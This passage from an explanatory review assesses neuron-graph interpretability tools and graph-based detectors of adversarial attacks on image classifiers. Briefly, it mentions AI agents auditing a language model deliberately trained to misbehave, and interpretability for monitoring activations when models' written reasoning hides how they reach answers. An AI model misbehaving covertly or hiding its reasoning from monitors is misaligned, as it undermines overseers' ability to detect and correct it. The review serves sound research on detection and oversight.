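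| Final cut | 7.5% of PageRank in each layer | 80% of influence in the whole graph |

PageRank's random surfer can illustrate both methods. In the language-model graph, the surfer starts at the output and steps backwards, choosing each edge with a probability equal to its share. A node's influence is the chance that the surfer passes through it, so an active feature with no path to the output has an influence of zero. Summit's surfer instead starts at channels that were often highly active, whether or not they affect the output.

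Because it uses absolute values, the pruning keeps features that strongly suppress the output as well as those that promote it. Using absolute values can also exaggerate effects that cancel. If a node receives +10, −10 and +1, the first two edges get about 48% each, although together they contribute nothing.

The cut-offs, like Summit's, are a matter of judgement. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary, chosen to balance detail against readability. For one prompt, lowering the node threshold from 95% to the default of 80% cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55. Completeness, their measure of how much of the input to important nodes the remaining graph accounts for, fell from 0.87 to 0.70. They did test the ranking against ablation on 20 prompts, and found that influence predicted the effect of removing a feature better than direct edges or activation did.

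By default, the graphs show only active features, so a graph of the example would omit h4 and could not show why x₁ matters to the choice between A and B. Most of the scores in this section have the same limitation. Ameisen and colleagues found that inactive features sometimes matter in language models. To look for them, they compared pairs of prompts, such as one with a famous name and one with an invented name, and examined features that were active in at least one of the two.

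## What analysts saw in the pictures

Hohman and colleagues used Summit to look for surprises in what InceptionV1 had learned about its classes. Their main example is the tench, a yellow-brown fish that the network classifies accurately. They found no channels for fish or water in the early layers of the tench graph, but many for fingers, hands and people. The first channels for fish and scales appear in mixed4d, a middle layer, and respond to a fish's body but not to its eyes, face or fins. Many of the image patches that most strongly activate the graph's channels show fingers holding a fish. They then looked at the photographs in the class and found that most showed a person holding a tench. They concluded that the network represents the tench by combining people detectors with detectors for scales and brown fish bodies.

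This is plausible, since hands would be a useful clue in these photographs. But the graph could look much the same if the final classification did not depend on the hands, because channels for hands fire when an image contains hands, and Summit selects channels that fire strongly and connect to other active channels. The graph does have edges from channels for people, scales and fish into a channel for hands holding fish, which is some evidence that the network combines these features. However, the graph stops at mixed5b, so it has no edge from that channel to the output "tench". An analyst could paint out the hands or ablate the channel and see whether the probability of "tench" falls, but Hohman and colleagues report neither test.

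The analysts made one comparison, with the lionfish, which they chose because people do not normally hold a fish with venomous spines. The lionfish graph contains no people detectors and few detectors for parts of a fish. Most of its channels respond to textures such as stripes and quills, and these feed a channel near the output that responds to orange fish in water. The comparison shows that people channels do not appear in the graph of every fish. It doesn't settle whether the network uses the hands in tench photographs, because the lionfish graph would have no people detectors either way.

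A similar doubt applies to their example of two bears. The graphs for "black bear" and "brown bear" share many channels in mixed4c and then diverge. Nearer the output, each class has its own channels for fur and face colour, alongside some that respond to bears in general. Hohman and colleagues infer that InceptionV1 appears to tell the two apart by colour, as a person might, but they caution that this is only one example. The colour difference is clearly present in the activations, but testing whether the network relies on it to classify the bears would require recoloured photographs. The cut-off can also exaggerate the contrast, because a channel that narrowly passes it for one bear and narrowly misses it for the other looks unique to the first.

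Other findings are safer because they make no claim about the output. In the early layers, the classes nearest to "horsecart" are machines such as the harvester, thresher and snowplow. In the middle layers they are bison, wild boar and ox, and in the last convolutional layer they are machines again. The horsecart graph contains people, spoked wheels, horses' hips and, later, horses' bodies with saddles and gear. The claim here is only that horsecarts activate many of the same channels as snowplows or oxen, and activation counts are a suitable measure of that. (The positions of the dots in the Embedding View are less reliable, because UMAP has to distort some distances to fit the data into two dimensions. The Class Sidebar's similarity ranking uses the counts themselves.)

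The number of channels in a row also varies between classes. In mixed5a, "strawberry" has a few large channels and "drum" has many smaller ones, which Hohman and colleagues take to mean that the network has specific strawberry detectors by that point but must combine several detectors to recognise a drum. They noticed that "zebra" and "green mamba" have only a few important channels even in the middle layers, and suggested that a network might classify such images without running its later layers. They proposed testing this by training a dense classifier on the maxima of each class's most active channels, but did not report running the experiment. It would measure how much information the highly active channels carry, though not how much of it InceptionV1 uses.

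### Channels that fire for everything

The five channels that Hohman and colleagues removed by hand are in Summit's first two layers, two in mixed3a and three in mixed3b. They inspected more than 100 classes by eye to confirm that these channels responded to irrelevant features whatever the image, and then checked all 1,000 classes by computer.

These channels are direct evidence that high activation doesn't necessarily mean a channel is important to a class. A channel that fires equally strongly for a tench and a strawberry can't, by itself, help the network tell them apart, yet Summit's activation score ranked it highly for both.

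The network may still depend on these channels. A channel that is always on can act like a bias, and removing it could disturb every later layer. One that responds to the image frame might help the network process the edges of a picture. Hohman and colleagues removed the channels only from the graphs, so their check does not test whether the network depends on them.

The dense-network influence score does not exclude such neurons. A neuron that always holds a large share of its layer's total gets an influence of 1 for every image, and an analyst who looks at one behaviour graph at a time can't notice this. Specialisation would help, because a neuron that is always among the most active has a specialisation close to 1 for both classes. An analyst who saw that an "influential" neuron had nearly equal specialisations for the two classes could set it aside without recognising what it responds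 to.

### A cancer classifier under three defences

An analyst has to work from the colours and counts in a behaviour graph, because it has no pictures of what its neurons respond to. In a 2022 study, Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues used such graphs to see how three defences against adversarial examples change the 770 dense neurons of their breast-cancer classifier.

The first defence, adversarial training, adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data and retrains the dense block.

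The second uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input from a compressed version. This process tends to remove noise. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues tried an initial autoencoder, which cleans the image before it enters VGG16, and a middle autoencoder, which cleans VGG16's features before they enter the dense block.

The third, prediction similarity, records submitted images without changing the classifier. It looks for runs of very similar images, because an attacker usually needs many slightly different queries to build an adversarial example.

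| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Success against existing adversarial examples | Performance against new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | | |
| Adversarial training | 84.3% | 90% | attackers can still make them without much difficulty |
| Middle autoencoder | 82.4% | 60.4% | harder to make, and some are visible to the eye |
| Initial autoencoder | 70.0% | 70.5% | harder to make, and some are visible to the eye |
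| Prediction similarity | 85.1% | 0% | detects 99.5% of attempts to make them |

The initial autoencoder produced the clearest change in the graphs. For one adversarial image, it cut the number of input neurons with nonzero values from 81 to 36 and raised the number of hidden neurons with nonzero values from 41 to 58. With the middle autoencoder, the same image had 91 nonzero input neurons and 25 nonzero hidden neurons.

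Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues call the fall from 41 to 25 insignificant, although it is about as large as the rise from 41 to 58. The results for the whole set of adversarial images support treating the two changes differently. With the initial autoencoder, almost every image had fewer active input neurons and more active hidden ones. With the middle autoencoder, most images had more active input neurons, with no clear trend in the hidden layer.

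Fewer inputs can activate more hidden neurons because some weights are negative, which lets an input hold a hidden neuron below zero. In the four-neuron example, x₁ keeps h4 inactive, and setting x₁ to zero activates h4.

The counts are sound evidence that the initial autoencoder changes how many neurons fire, but not of why it stops attacks. The autoencoder also reduces ordinary accuracy more than the other defences do, and it may simply blur the images so that VGG16 finds fewer features in them. If so, ordinary images would lose input neurons too, and the drop from 81 to 36 would have little to do with the attacker's noise. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues made this comparison only for adversarial images, so the counts can't show whether blurring is the cause.

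For adversarial training, "Influence and impact" studies 1,000 adversarial examples. For each one, it counts the non-zero connections from the hidden layer to the output layer that differ between the original classifier and the retrained one. This count correlated at 0.756 with how reliably the retrained classifier had learned the example.

The correlation is fairly strong, but some correlation was to be expected. The original classifier got these examples wrong, so the retrained classifier's output has to change a lot for it to get one firmly right. That requires changes in the hidden activations or in the output layer's weights and biases. The correlation suggests that bigger corrections involve more neurons. It doesn't show which changed connections made the difference, and some of them may have moved the output in the wrong direction.

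### The input layer that should not have changed

Another result is hard to reconcile with the printed impact formula. After adversarial training, Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues saw large changes in the input layer of the dense block and smaller ones in the hidden layer, and took this as a sign of the input layer's importance. But they had not retrained VGG16, and they used the same image in both graphs, so, as they point out, the features entering the dense block were identical. An input neuron has no incoming connections within the block, so retraining should not have changed its impact under the formula.

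The software may have included the outgoing weights, which the retraining did change, or it may have rescaled each graph's values separately before subtracting. Until someone checks the code, the changed input layer is weak evidence about what adversarial training does.

Separate scales would be consistent with the paper's warning against comparing impact values between behaviour graphs. Counting active neurons avoids this comparison, but some of the pictures subtract one graph's impacts from another's, which goes against the warning unless the two graphs happen to share a scale.

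The study also followed an attack as it happened. The prediction-similarity defence detected it at step 12, but Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues let it continue to step 100, when it had produced an adversarial example. Consecutive images were almost the same, yet even an early step changed the graph considerably. The largest changes were again in the input layer. Here the formula alone explains the pattern. The classifier's weights stayed fixed, so a hidden neuron that fires in both graphs shows no change in impact.

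### Neurons that lean towards one class

These pictures led Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues to study the input neurons more closely, using the class frequencies that later became the specialisation score. They listed ten neurons that were active much more often for one class than for the other across the 69,381 test images.

| Neuron | Active for non-cancer images | Active for cancer images | Accuracy of guessing from this neuron alone |
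|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 73% | 20% | 77% |
| 226 | 87% | 34% | 76% |
| 44 | 59% | 14% | 72% |
| 486 | 83% | 40% | 72% |
| 124 | 53% | 13% | 70% |
| 435 | 43% | 6% | 69% |
| 254 | 28% | 64% | 68% |
| 40 | 7% | 42% | 68% |
| 265 | 17% | 48% | 66% |
| 76 | 15% | 45% | 65% |

The last column is calculated from the frequencies, assuming equal numbers of images in each class and a guess based only on whether the neuron is active. Guessing from neuron 28 alone would be right for 77% of these images. This is surprisingly close to the full classifier's 85.1%, though that figure depends on the dataset's own mix of classes. With so many images, chance can't explain differences of this size.

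The table is good evidence that these neurons carry information about the class, but weaker evidence that the classifier uses them. The dense block could give a neuron like 28 a small weight and get the same information from others. The study does not report the weights leaving these neurons.

Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues then checked how the ten neurons behaved during attacks. When an attack made the model classify a non-cancer image as cancer, the neurons associated with non-cancer had less and less impact, and those associated with cancer had more. Attacks on cancer images had the opposite effect. The paper illustrates this with one image from each class.

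This is probably the study's most convincing use of a neuron score. They picked the ten neurons from test images before looking at the attacks, so they could not have chosen them to fit the attacks. Still, the attack changes many neurons at once, so some of the ten may have changed only because they respond to the same features as the neurons that changed the prediction.

### Comparing images before and after an attack

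*Bluff* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020) adapts Summit's approach for adversarial examples. The tool, also called Bluff, visualises how InceptionV1 responds to ordinary images of one class, ordinary images of the class the attacker wants the network to predict, and images that an attack has successfully altered. It scores each channel by its median maximum activation over the images in a set and keeps the highest-scoring channels in each layer.

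Bluff colours channels according to where they scored highly. Green channels are important only for the original class, blue ones only for the target class and orange ones for both. Red channels are important only for the attacked images. Bluff can also highlight the channels whose activation the attack raised or lowered most.

These comparisons handle always-active channels better than Summit does. A channel that fires for everything would usually be orange, so an analyst would be unlikely to attribute it to the attack. Subtracting the ordinary activation from the attacked one also removes any constant activation. The attacked photographs show the same scenes as the originals, so their subject matter can't explain the changes, whereas it could explain the hands in the tench graph.

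Das and colleagues' explanations for individual channels are more speculative. One attack made the network classify giant pandas as armadillos, and a channel for brown birds became more active. They suggest that a small, roundish, brown bird looks more like an armadillo than a panda does. Channels for scales, bumps and mesh became active in later layers. Another attack made the network classify diamondback snakes as vine snakes. Channels for blue things, such as blue birds, became active, although vine snakes are green. Das and colleagues interpret the blue channels as an alternative route to the channels for green leaves and green bumps that the network associates with vine snakes.

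Both explanations are reasonable, but they are so flexible that it is hard to think of a channel that would fit neither. One explains the brown-bird channel by its resemblance to the target, and the other explains the blue channels as a way to work around the lack of a resemblance.

Das and colleagues also compared weaker and stronger attacks by counting red channels among the most activated 30% in each layer.

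| Original class and target class | Red channels, weaker attack | Red channels, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Diamondback snake to vine snake | 28 | 9 |
| Ambulance to street sign | 42 | 16 |
| Giant panda to armadillo | 29 | 8 |

For the snakes, the red channels responded to an odd mix of things, including spider legs, blue birds and car hoods. Das and colleagues conclude that weaker attacks rely on many unrelated features to cause misclassification.

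That may be right, and the pattern is consistent across the three pairs. However, Bluff includes only successful attacks. A weak attack probably succeeds on fewer images, and on those that the network was already close to misclassifying. The median activation over a small or unusual set is more erratic, so unrelated channels could reach the top of the list by chance. One could separate this effect from a real difference in strategy by comparing the two attacks only on images where both succeed.

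Das and colleagues suggest that a defence could block the alternative routes. This would also test their explanation: if the network depends on the blue channels, blocking them should make the attack on the snakes fail. Bluff couldn't yet delete a neuron and rerun the network, but the team planned to add this feature.

### Graphs of language models

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. These graphs support claims about the output better than Summit's do, because their edges and pruning measure effects, as the previous section described. But someone still has to work out what the nodes mean. Anthropic reported that this took a few hours even for prompts of tens of words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

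One of the best-understood graphs concerns the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers who studied several models by hand found much the same two steps. The model first retrieves the fact that Dallas is in Texas, then the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas.

Arora and colleagues built ADAG to do this reading automatically. For each neuron it keeps, ADAG records which words in the prompt activated it and which possible next words it made more or less likely. It then groups neurons with similar records and uses language models to describe each group. Another language model uses each description to predict the group's values on the example prompts, without seeing the actual values. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

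The descriptions were tested on eight groups of neurons that researchers had previously selected by hand for the Dallas question. An expert and the automatic system each wrote descriptions from the same information. For the words that activate a group, the expert's average score was 0.779 and the system's was 0.774. For the group's effect on the next word, the expert's average was 0.648 and the system's was 0.812.

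The gap in the second pair is large, but the comparison somewhat favours the system. It produced 20 descriptions for each group, and Arora and colleagues used the one with the highest score. A language model also did the scoring, and it may work better with another model's wording than with a person's. The comparison used only one expert and eight groups, so it is stronger evidence that automatic descriptions are usable than that they are better than human ones.

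Arora and colleagues also ablated the groups ADAG had labelled for the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B, and the results supported the labels. The model originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When they ablated a group labelled as producing the first part of a capital city's name, the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. When they ablated a group labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7% and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Ablating most of the other groups one at a time had little effect on the top answers. In a separate test, changing the activations of particular groups greatly altered how often the model gave harmful medical advice.

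Hohman and colleagues had no such check on their labels. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a recent essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata recalls that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easily interpretable when researchers first studied them. A late channel that Summit's users call "orange fish" might therefore also respond to other things, which the ten image patches on display may not show.

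Cammarata now thinks the difficulty came mostly from the network's architecture and from weak tools. After changes to the architecture, but not to the training data or model size, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, welcomes the work but notes that these two percentages are not directly comparable.

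If Cammarata is right, analysts will be able to label the nodes of a neuron graph much more reliably, but activation will be no better a measure of importance. An analyst could be certain that a channel detects hands and still not know whether recognising a tench depends on that channel.

### Tests with users

Hohman and colleagues report no user study of Summit. They presented it to machine-learning researchers in industry and government laboratories and discussed plans for long-term studies on the researchers' own models. Das and colleagues mention positive preliminary feedback on Bluff and say they plan user studies. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues interpreted their own graphs in the 2022 study of defences.

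The tench example shows why a control group would be useful. Anyone scrolling through the tench photographs would probably notice the hands quickly without a graph. Summit did give Hohman and colleagues a reason to look at those photographs in particular, which is valuable when there are 1,000 classes. But we can't tell from a success chosen by the tool's designers how often the tool finds something a simpler method would miss, or how often it leads people to look for a problem that isn't there.

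An experimenter could train some classifiers with a known flaw and some without it. One group of users would get the graphs, and another would get only the images and the classifier's predictions. The experimenter could then compare how many flaws each group found and how many false alarms it raised.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that shared some of these features but used AI agents instead of people. The agents had to investigate a language model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with access to natural language autoencoders did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

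That tool consists of two language models trained together, and it produces text rather than a graph. One model turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward descriptions for being easy to understand or true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they used independent methods to check what the tool seemed to reveal about Claude Opus 4.6.

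### A change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models completely. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had historically tried to break neural networks down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. Over the past year, it had shifted substantially towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new research on models' cognition at other levels of abstraction.

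Lindsey says developers increasingly need interpretability to understand misbehaviour after it happens and to catch it during training and use. Language models' written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how they reach their answers, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

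Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly and using empirical feedback to measure progress.

Both teams study language models, so their decisions are not judgements of Summit or of graphs of small dense networks. A dense block of 770 neurons is also far easier to examine completely than a language model. But the practical standard they describe can be applied to the 2024 influence and impact scores, because Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues designed the scores for a specific task, detecting adversarial examples.

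## Whether the scores help detect manipulated inputs

Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues trained a second network to detect adversarial examples from the four 2024 scores. Across three kinds of attack, it correctly labelled 92.2% of images as attacked or untouched, so the scores carry information about manipulation. Influence alone did almost as well. But a detector can succeed even if the high-scoring neurons did not produce the classifier's prediction, and part of the accuracy may have a simpler explanation than the paper suggests.

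### The classifier, the attacks and the images

As in the 2022 study of defences, Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues used VGG16 with a dense block to classify images of breast tissue. They attacked the test images with three methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the pixels in one step, in the direction that increases the classifier's error. The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) take many smaller steps. The 2025 slides list 10 steps for BIM and 40 for PGD, with a limit of 5/255 of the pixel range for all three attacks.

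The detectors' data consisted of 9,489 images altered with FGSM, 9,378 with BIM and 8,087 with PGD, plus the original of each. This pairing is a strength of the experiment because both groups show the same tissue, so a detector can't succeed by learning which kinds of tissue are easy to attack. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues trained one detector for each attack and another on all three sets together, using 80% of the images for training and 20% for testing.

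### How graph convolution combines the scores

For every neuron, the detector receives five numbers: impact, influence, input proportion and a specialisation for each of the two classes. It also receives an adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 wherever a connection joins two neurons and a 0 elsewhere. It does not receive the connection weights.

The detector is a graph convolutional network, in which each node repeatedly mixes its own numbers with those of its neighbours. A typical layer computes

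H′ = tanh(Â H W)

where H has a row for each neuron and a column for each score. The matrix Â, which comes from the adjacency matrix, blends each row with the rows of neighbouring neurons. W holds weights that the detector learns and applies to every neuron alike, and tanh squeezes the results into the range from −1 to 1. After one layer, a neuron's row reflects its direct neighbours, and after two it also reflects their neighbours.

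Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues took their architecture from a fake-news detector. Four graph layers produce 97 numbers per neuron, two ordinary convolutional layers condense them, and a dense layer of 200 neurons leads to the two outputs, "attacked" and "untouched".

### How accurate the detector was

The table gives accuracy on images held out from training. The first row gives the accuracy of a separate graph detector for each attack, and its last column is for the detector trained on all three attacks. The plain network, from the 2025 slides, has one hidden layer of 200 neurons and no graph layers.

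| Detector | FGSM | BIM | PGD | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network with the four scores | 88.3% | 96.9% | 95.7% | 92.2% |
| Plain network | 81.4% | 91.7% | 89.3% | 84.7% |
| NSS | 80.8% | 80.3% | 81.4% | |
| KD+BU | 72.8% | 79.5% | 77.0% | |
| LID | 67.7% | 68.3% | 68.6% | |

The last three are existing detectors. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues ran them on their own data, using slightly modified code from a 2022 review by Aldahdooh and colleagues. NSS is based on disturbed statistics in the image, KD+BU relies partly on the classifier's uncertainty, and LID uses the distances between a sample and its neighbours. The graph detector beat the best of them by about 8 points on FGSM and by 14 to 17 on the other attacks.

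Half of the test images were attacked, which would be very unusual in practice. The paper gives overall accuracy without separating false alarms from missed attacks. If the combined detector made both kinds of error at the same rate, it would flag 7.8% of untouched images. In a hospital where one image in 1,000 was manipulated, that would mean about 78 false alarms for each attack.

The slides also report that detection cuts the success rate of FGSM from 47.4% to 5.5%, of BIM from 93.8% to 2.9% and of PGD from 80.9% to 3.5%. These figures match the original success rates multiplied by the detectors' overall error rates. For FGSM, 0.4744 × (1 − 0.8832) is 0.055. This calculation assumes that a detector's miss rate on attacked images equals its overall error rate. With equal numbers of attacked and untouched images, the miss rate could be between zero and twice the error rate, so FGSM's remaining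 success rate could be as high as 11%.

### What each score contributes

To see how useful each score was, Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues trained further detectors on all three attacks with only one score at a time.

| Scores available to the detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All four | 92.2% |
| Influence only | 91.3% |
| Impact only | 90.5% |
| Specialisation only | 86.0% |
| Input proportion only | 85.3% |

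Influence alone comes within a point of the full set, even though it reduces each activation to 0 or 1. Much of the difference between attacked and clean images therefore seems to lie in which neurons are among the most active.

The result for input proportion is more surprising, because in this classifier the score amounts to one number per image, the fraction of VGG16 features that are not zero. Either that number alone can classify 85% of the images correctly, or the detector gets more information from the adjacency matrix. The first explanation would be easy to check by setting a threshold on the number of non-zero features and measuring its accuracy.

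Specialisation may detect much the same thing as input proportion. In this classifier, specialisation varies between images only in the input neurons of the dense block, where it drops to zero when a VGG16 feature is absent. The similar accuracies of the two measures would fit with this.

The slides add leave-one-out tests, in which the detector uses every score except one. Removing influence lowered accuracy on FGSM from 84.4% to 83.5%. Removing impact lowered it from 96.1% to 94.5% on BIM and from 95.2% to 92.9% on PGD. Without specialisation, overall accuracy was 91.9%, almost unchanged. The scores therefore overlap a great deal, as expected of measures based on the same activations. Neural networks vary somewhat from one training run to the next, and the slides report no repeated runs, so a difference of less than a percentage point may be due to chance.

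The most useful missing comparison is with a graph detector that receives the activations instead of the scores. If it also reached 92%, the scores would be unnecessary for detection. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues discuss a 2020 detector by Pawlicki and colleagues that takes all of a model's activations as one long list. They compare it with their own detector only in theory, because it was built for network traffic.

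### Training on one attack and testing on another

A defender can't know in advance which attack will come, so the slides test each detector on all three.

| Detector trained on | Tested on FGSM | Tested on BIM | Tested on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 88.3% | 71.0% | 69.2% |
| BIM | 87.0% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| PGD | 86.5% | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| All three | 84.4% | 96.1% | 95.2% |

The detectors trained on BIM and PGD each work well on the other's attack, which is unsurprising because both attacks repeat small steps under the same limit. Their accuracy on FGSM is more impressive. The detector trained on FGSM does much worse on BIM and PGD, at around 70% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%.

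The BIM detector does better than the combined detector on every attack, including FGSM, although only the combined detector was trained on FGSM images. It also does better than the PGD detector on PGD. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues suggest that BIM images are better training data because they contain fewer ineffective changes. But the BIM set is also larger than the PGD set, and differences of one to three points could come from variation between training runs. Some of the test images may also have been in the detector's training data.

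### Copies of the same image

The three sets of originals probably overlap. The reported success rates match the sizes of the sets if Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues tried FGSM on 20,000 images and the other two attacks on 10,000 each. If BIM and PGD started from the same 10,000 images, at least 7,465 originals are in both sets. An original always produces the same scores, so the combined data would contain thousands of duplicates.

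The paper describes an 80/20 split but no step to keep versions of an image together. If an original occurs twice and one copy is in the test set, a random split gives an 80% chance that the other is in the training set. If it occurs three times, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is 96%. The detector could then label the test copy correctly from memory. The BIM and PGD versions of an image may also be similar enough that training on one helps the detector label the other. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues saw no notable overfitting, meaning that the detector did about as well on test images as on training images, but test images that duplicate training images would hide overfitting.

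This problem probably didn't raise the combined detector's 92.2% by much. That figure is slightly below the average for the three separate detectors, about 93.5%, and each of those used a set in which every original appears only once. In those sets, an attacked image in the test data may have its original in the training data, but the two have opposite labels, so memorising the original would tend to mislead the detector. The transfer results are more doubtful. If the BIM detector was tested on the whole PGD set, it had already trained on many of the untouched images. Assigning each original and all its altered versions to the same side of the split would fix the problem.

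### Whether the wiring helps

Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues attribute the graph detector's lead over the plain network to topology, the pattern of connections between neurons. According to the slides, the comparison "unequivocally" supports the importance of topology.

A dense block has the same wiring for every image. Each hidden neuron connects to every input neuron and every output neuron, so the adjacency matrix records only which layer each neuron belongs to. In the four-neuron example, h1 to h4 all have the same neighbours, so the first graph layer adds the same amount to each. With influence as the score, that amount depends only on how many neurons are flagged in the neighbouring layers. It can't distinguish h2, which decides the prediction, from h1, which has no effect on it.

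The wiring could vary between images if the software leaves out connections that carry an activation of zero, as the drawings do for input neurons. The average input proportion in the dataset implies that only about 64 of the 512 VGG16 features are non-zero for a typical image. The detector could therefore identify exactly which features are non-zero from an adjacency matrix that omits the zero connections, which could explain its high accuracy with input proportion alone. However, this information is about activations, and a plain network could receive it as a list of 512 ones and zeros.

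The two detectors differ in depth as well as in their use of a graph. The graph network has four graph layers and two convolutional layers before its dense part, while the plain network has a single hidden layer. The slides do not specify what the plain network received as input. Its 84.7% is slightly lower than the graph detector's 85.3% with input proportion alone. A plain network with access to all the activations could count the zeros too, so this one may have received less information or used it poorly. The missing details may be in Echeberria Barrio's doctoral thesis, *Exploring artificial neural network behavior under evasion attacks* (2026), whose defence the University of the Basque Country scheduled for 18 June 2026.

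A better test of topology would keep the graph network and change only the adjacency matrix. One version could connect each neuron only to itself, and another could connect neurons at random. If accuracy stayed near 92% in both, the original connections between neurons would not be the reason for the detector's accuracy.

### From a detected attack to an important neuron

The detector learned only to tell whether an image had been altered, so it may rely on neurons like h1 that have no effect on the classifier's output.

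Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues propose applying explanation methods to the trained detector to find the classifier's "vulnerable neurons", and then building defences around those neurons. This would find the neurons that the detector relies on. Some of them may help change the classifier's prediction, but others may only respond to the attack, and protecting those would not stop it. An analyst could separate the two groups by restoring one neuron at a time to its value for the original image and checking whether the prediction changes back.

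The detector might even respond to added noise in general. FGSM apparently failed to change the classifier's prediction on about 10,500 of the images it was tried on. Those images contain noise of the same strength as the successful attacks, but the size of the FGSM set suggests that the detector's data excluded them. If the detector flags them as often as the successful attacks, it is detecting the noise and not the change of prediction. It might still be useful for security, but we would learn very little from it about how the classifier reached its answer.

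### Graphs built from weights or relevance

Other researchers have built detectors on graphs that do account for what a neuron passes on. They used different images, classifiers and attacks, so their accuracies can't be compared directly with the 2024 results, but their experiments include several controls that the 2024 study lacks.

Gebhart and Schrater (2017), in *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, gave each edge the absolute value of activation times weight. An edge from a neuron like h1 to the output would have a value of zero. They kept the strongest 1% of edges in each layer and added these to an empty graph one by one, strongest first. As edges are added, groups of connected neurons appear. Persistent homology, a method from topology, records how long each group lasts before it merges with another.

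In a small classifier of handwritten digits, attacked images produced many more edges in the long-lasting groups than unaltered images did. A detector that only counted these edges correctly classified 96.9% of 900 images, half of them attacked. For attacks designed to make the classifier confident in the wrong answer, the detector was right 98.4% of the time and missed no attacked images.

However, those are the best results from several settings, and they depend heavily on the threshold for how long a group must last to count. Lowering that threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced accuracy from 96.9% to 81.6%. Gebhart and Schrater compared the settings on the test images themselves, which makes the best one look better than it would on new images. The 450 attacked images also came from only 50 originals.

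In *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022) used the same edge values but kept the edges whose weights had grown least during training. They hypothesised that ordinary images mostly use well-trained connections, while attacks exploit the less-trained ones. The selection depends only on the network, so the graph has the same edges for every image and only their values differ.

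Goibert and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of topology. They compared their detector with one that received the same edge values as a plain list, without a topological summary. The plain-list detector was competitive with existing detectors on small networks, but the topological detector did better overall, especially on larger networks. The comparison somewhat favours the topological detector, because they chose the fraction of edges to keep by optimising that detector and then used the same fraction for the plain list.

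Goibert and colleagues also trained their main detectors only on untouched images, warning that training on known attacks gives a false sense of security. In one test with PGD, their detector scored 0.884 with attacked images in its training data and 0.873 without them, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. LID fell further, from 0.835 to 0.776. The 2024 detector always trained on attacked images, and the FGSM detector's results on the other attacks show how much this can affect detection. But on a harder task with 100 classes, Goibert and colleagues' detector barely detected two of the three attacks tested.

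A third approach scores edges by their relevance to the output. Nwaigwe, Carboni and colleagues (2023), in *Graph-based methods coupled with specific distributional distances for adversarial attack detection*, computed these scores with layer-wise relevance propagation and kept the top 1% of edges. Three of their classifiers, like the 2024 one, have a dense block on top of a pretrained convolutional network, and they likewise drew the graph only for the dense block. One of their measures is a neuron's degree, the number of its outgoing edges that were kept minus the number of incoming edges that were kept.

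Using a simple statistical model applied to the degrees, they detected FGSM and PGD almost perfectly. Their attacks could change pixels by more than those in the 2024 study (up to 10% of the pixel range for FGSM and 5% for PGD, compared with about 2%), which probably made them easier to detect. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, was harder to detect. For two of these three classifiers, the same model caught more than 90% of the attacked images but also flagged 16% to 24% of the untouched ones. For the third, VGG19, it missed most attacks. On small everyday photographs, it passed 99.8% of untouched images but caught only 4.2% of the attacked ones. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues name Carlini–Wagner as one of the main attacks but did not test their detector on it.

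The graphs did contain signs of the attack. Nwaigwe and colleagues also tried a method that compares each neuron's degree with its usual values for untouched and for attacked images of the predicted class. On the same classifier and attack, it scored 0.974 on the scale from 0.5 to 1. A detector's accuracy therefore depends on both the scores and the model that uses them, so a low result for input proportion or specialisation doesn't prove that the score lacks information. All of these detectors need testing against attackers who know about them.

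## What happens when high-scoring neurons are removed

If the influence score identifies the neurons responsible for a prediction, removing them should change the prediction more than removing other neurons. No published experiment appears to have tested this with the 2024 influence or impact scores. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues used the scores as input to a detector and left the classifier intact. The evidence on removal comes from experiments with other scores, mostly on other kinds of network.

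### How the test works

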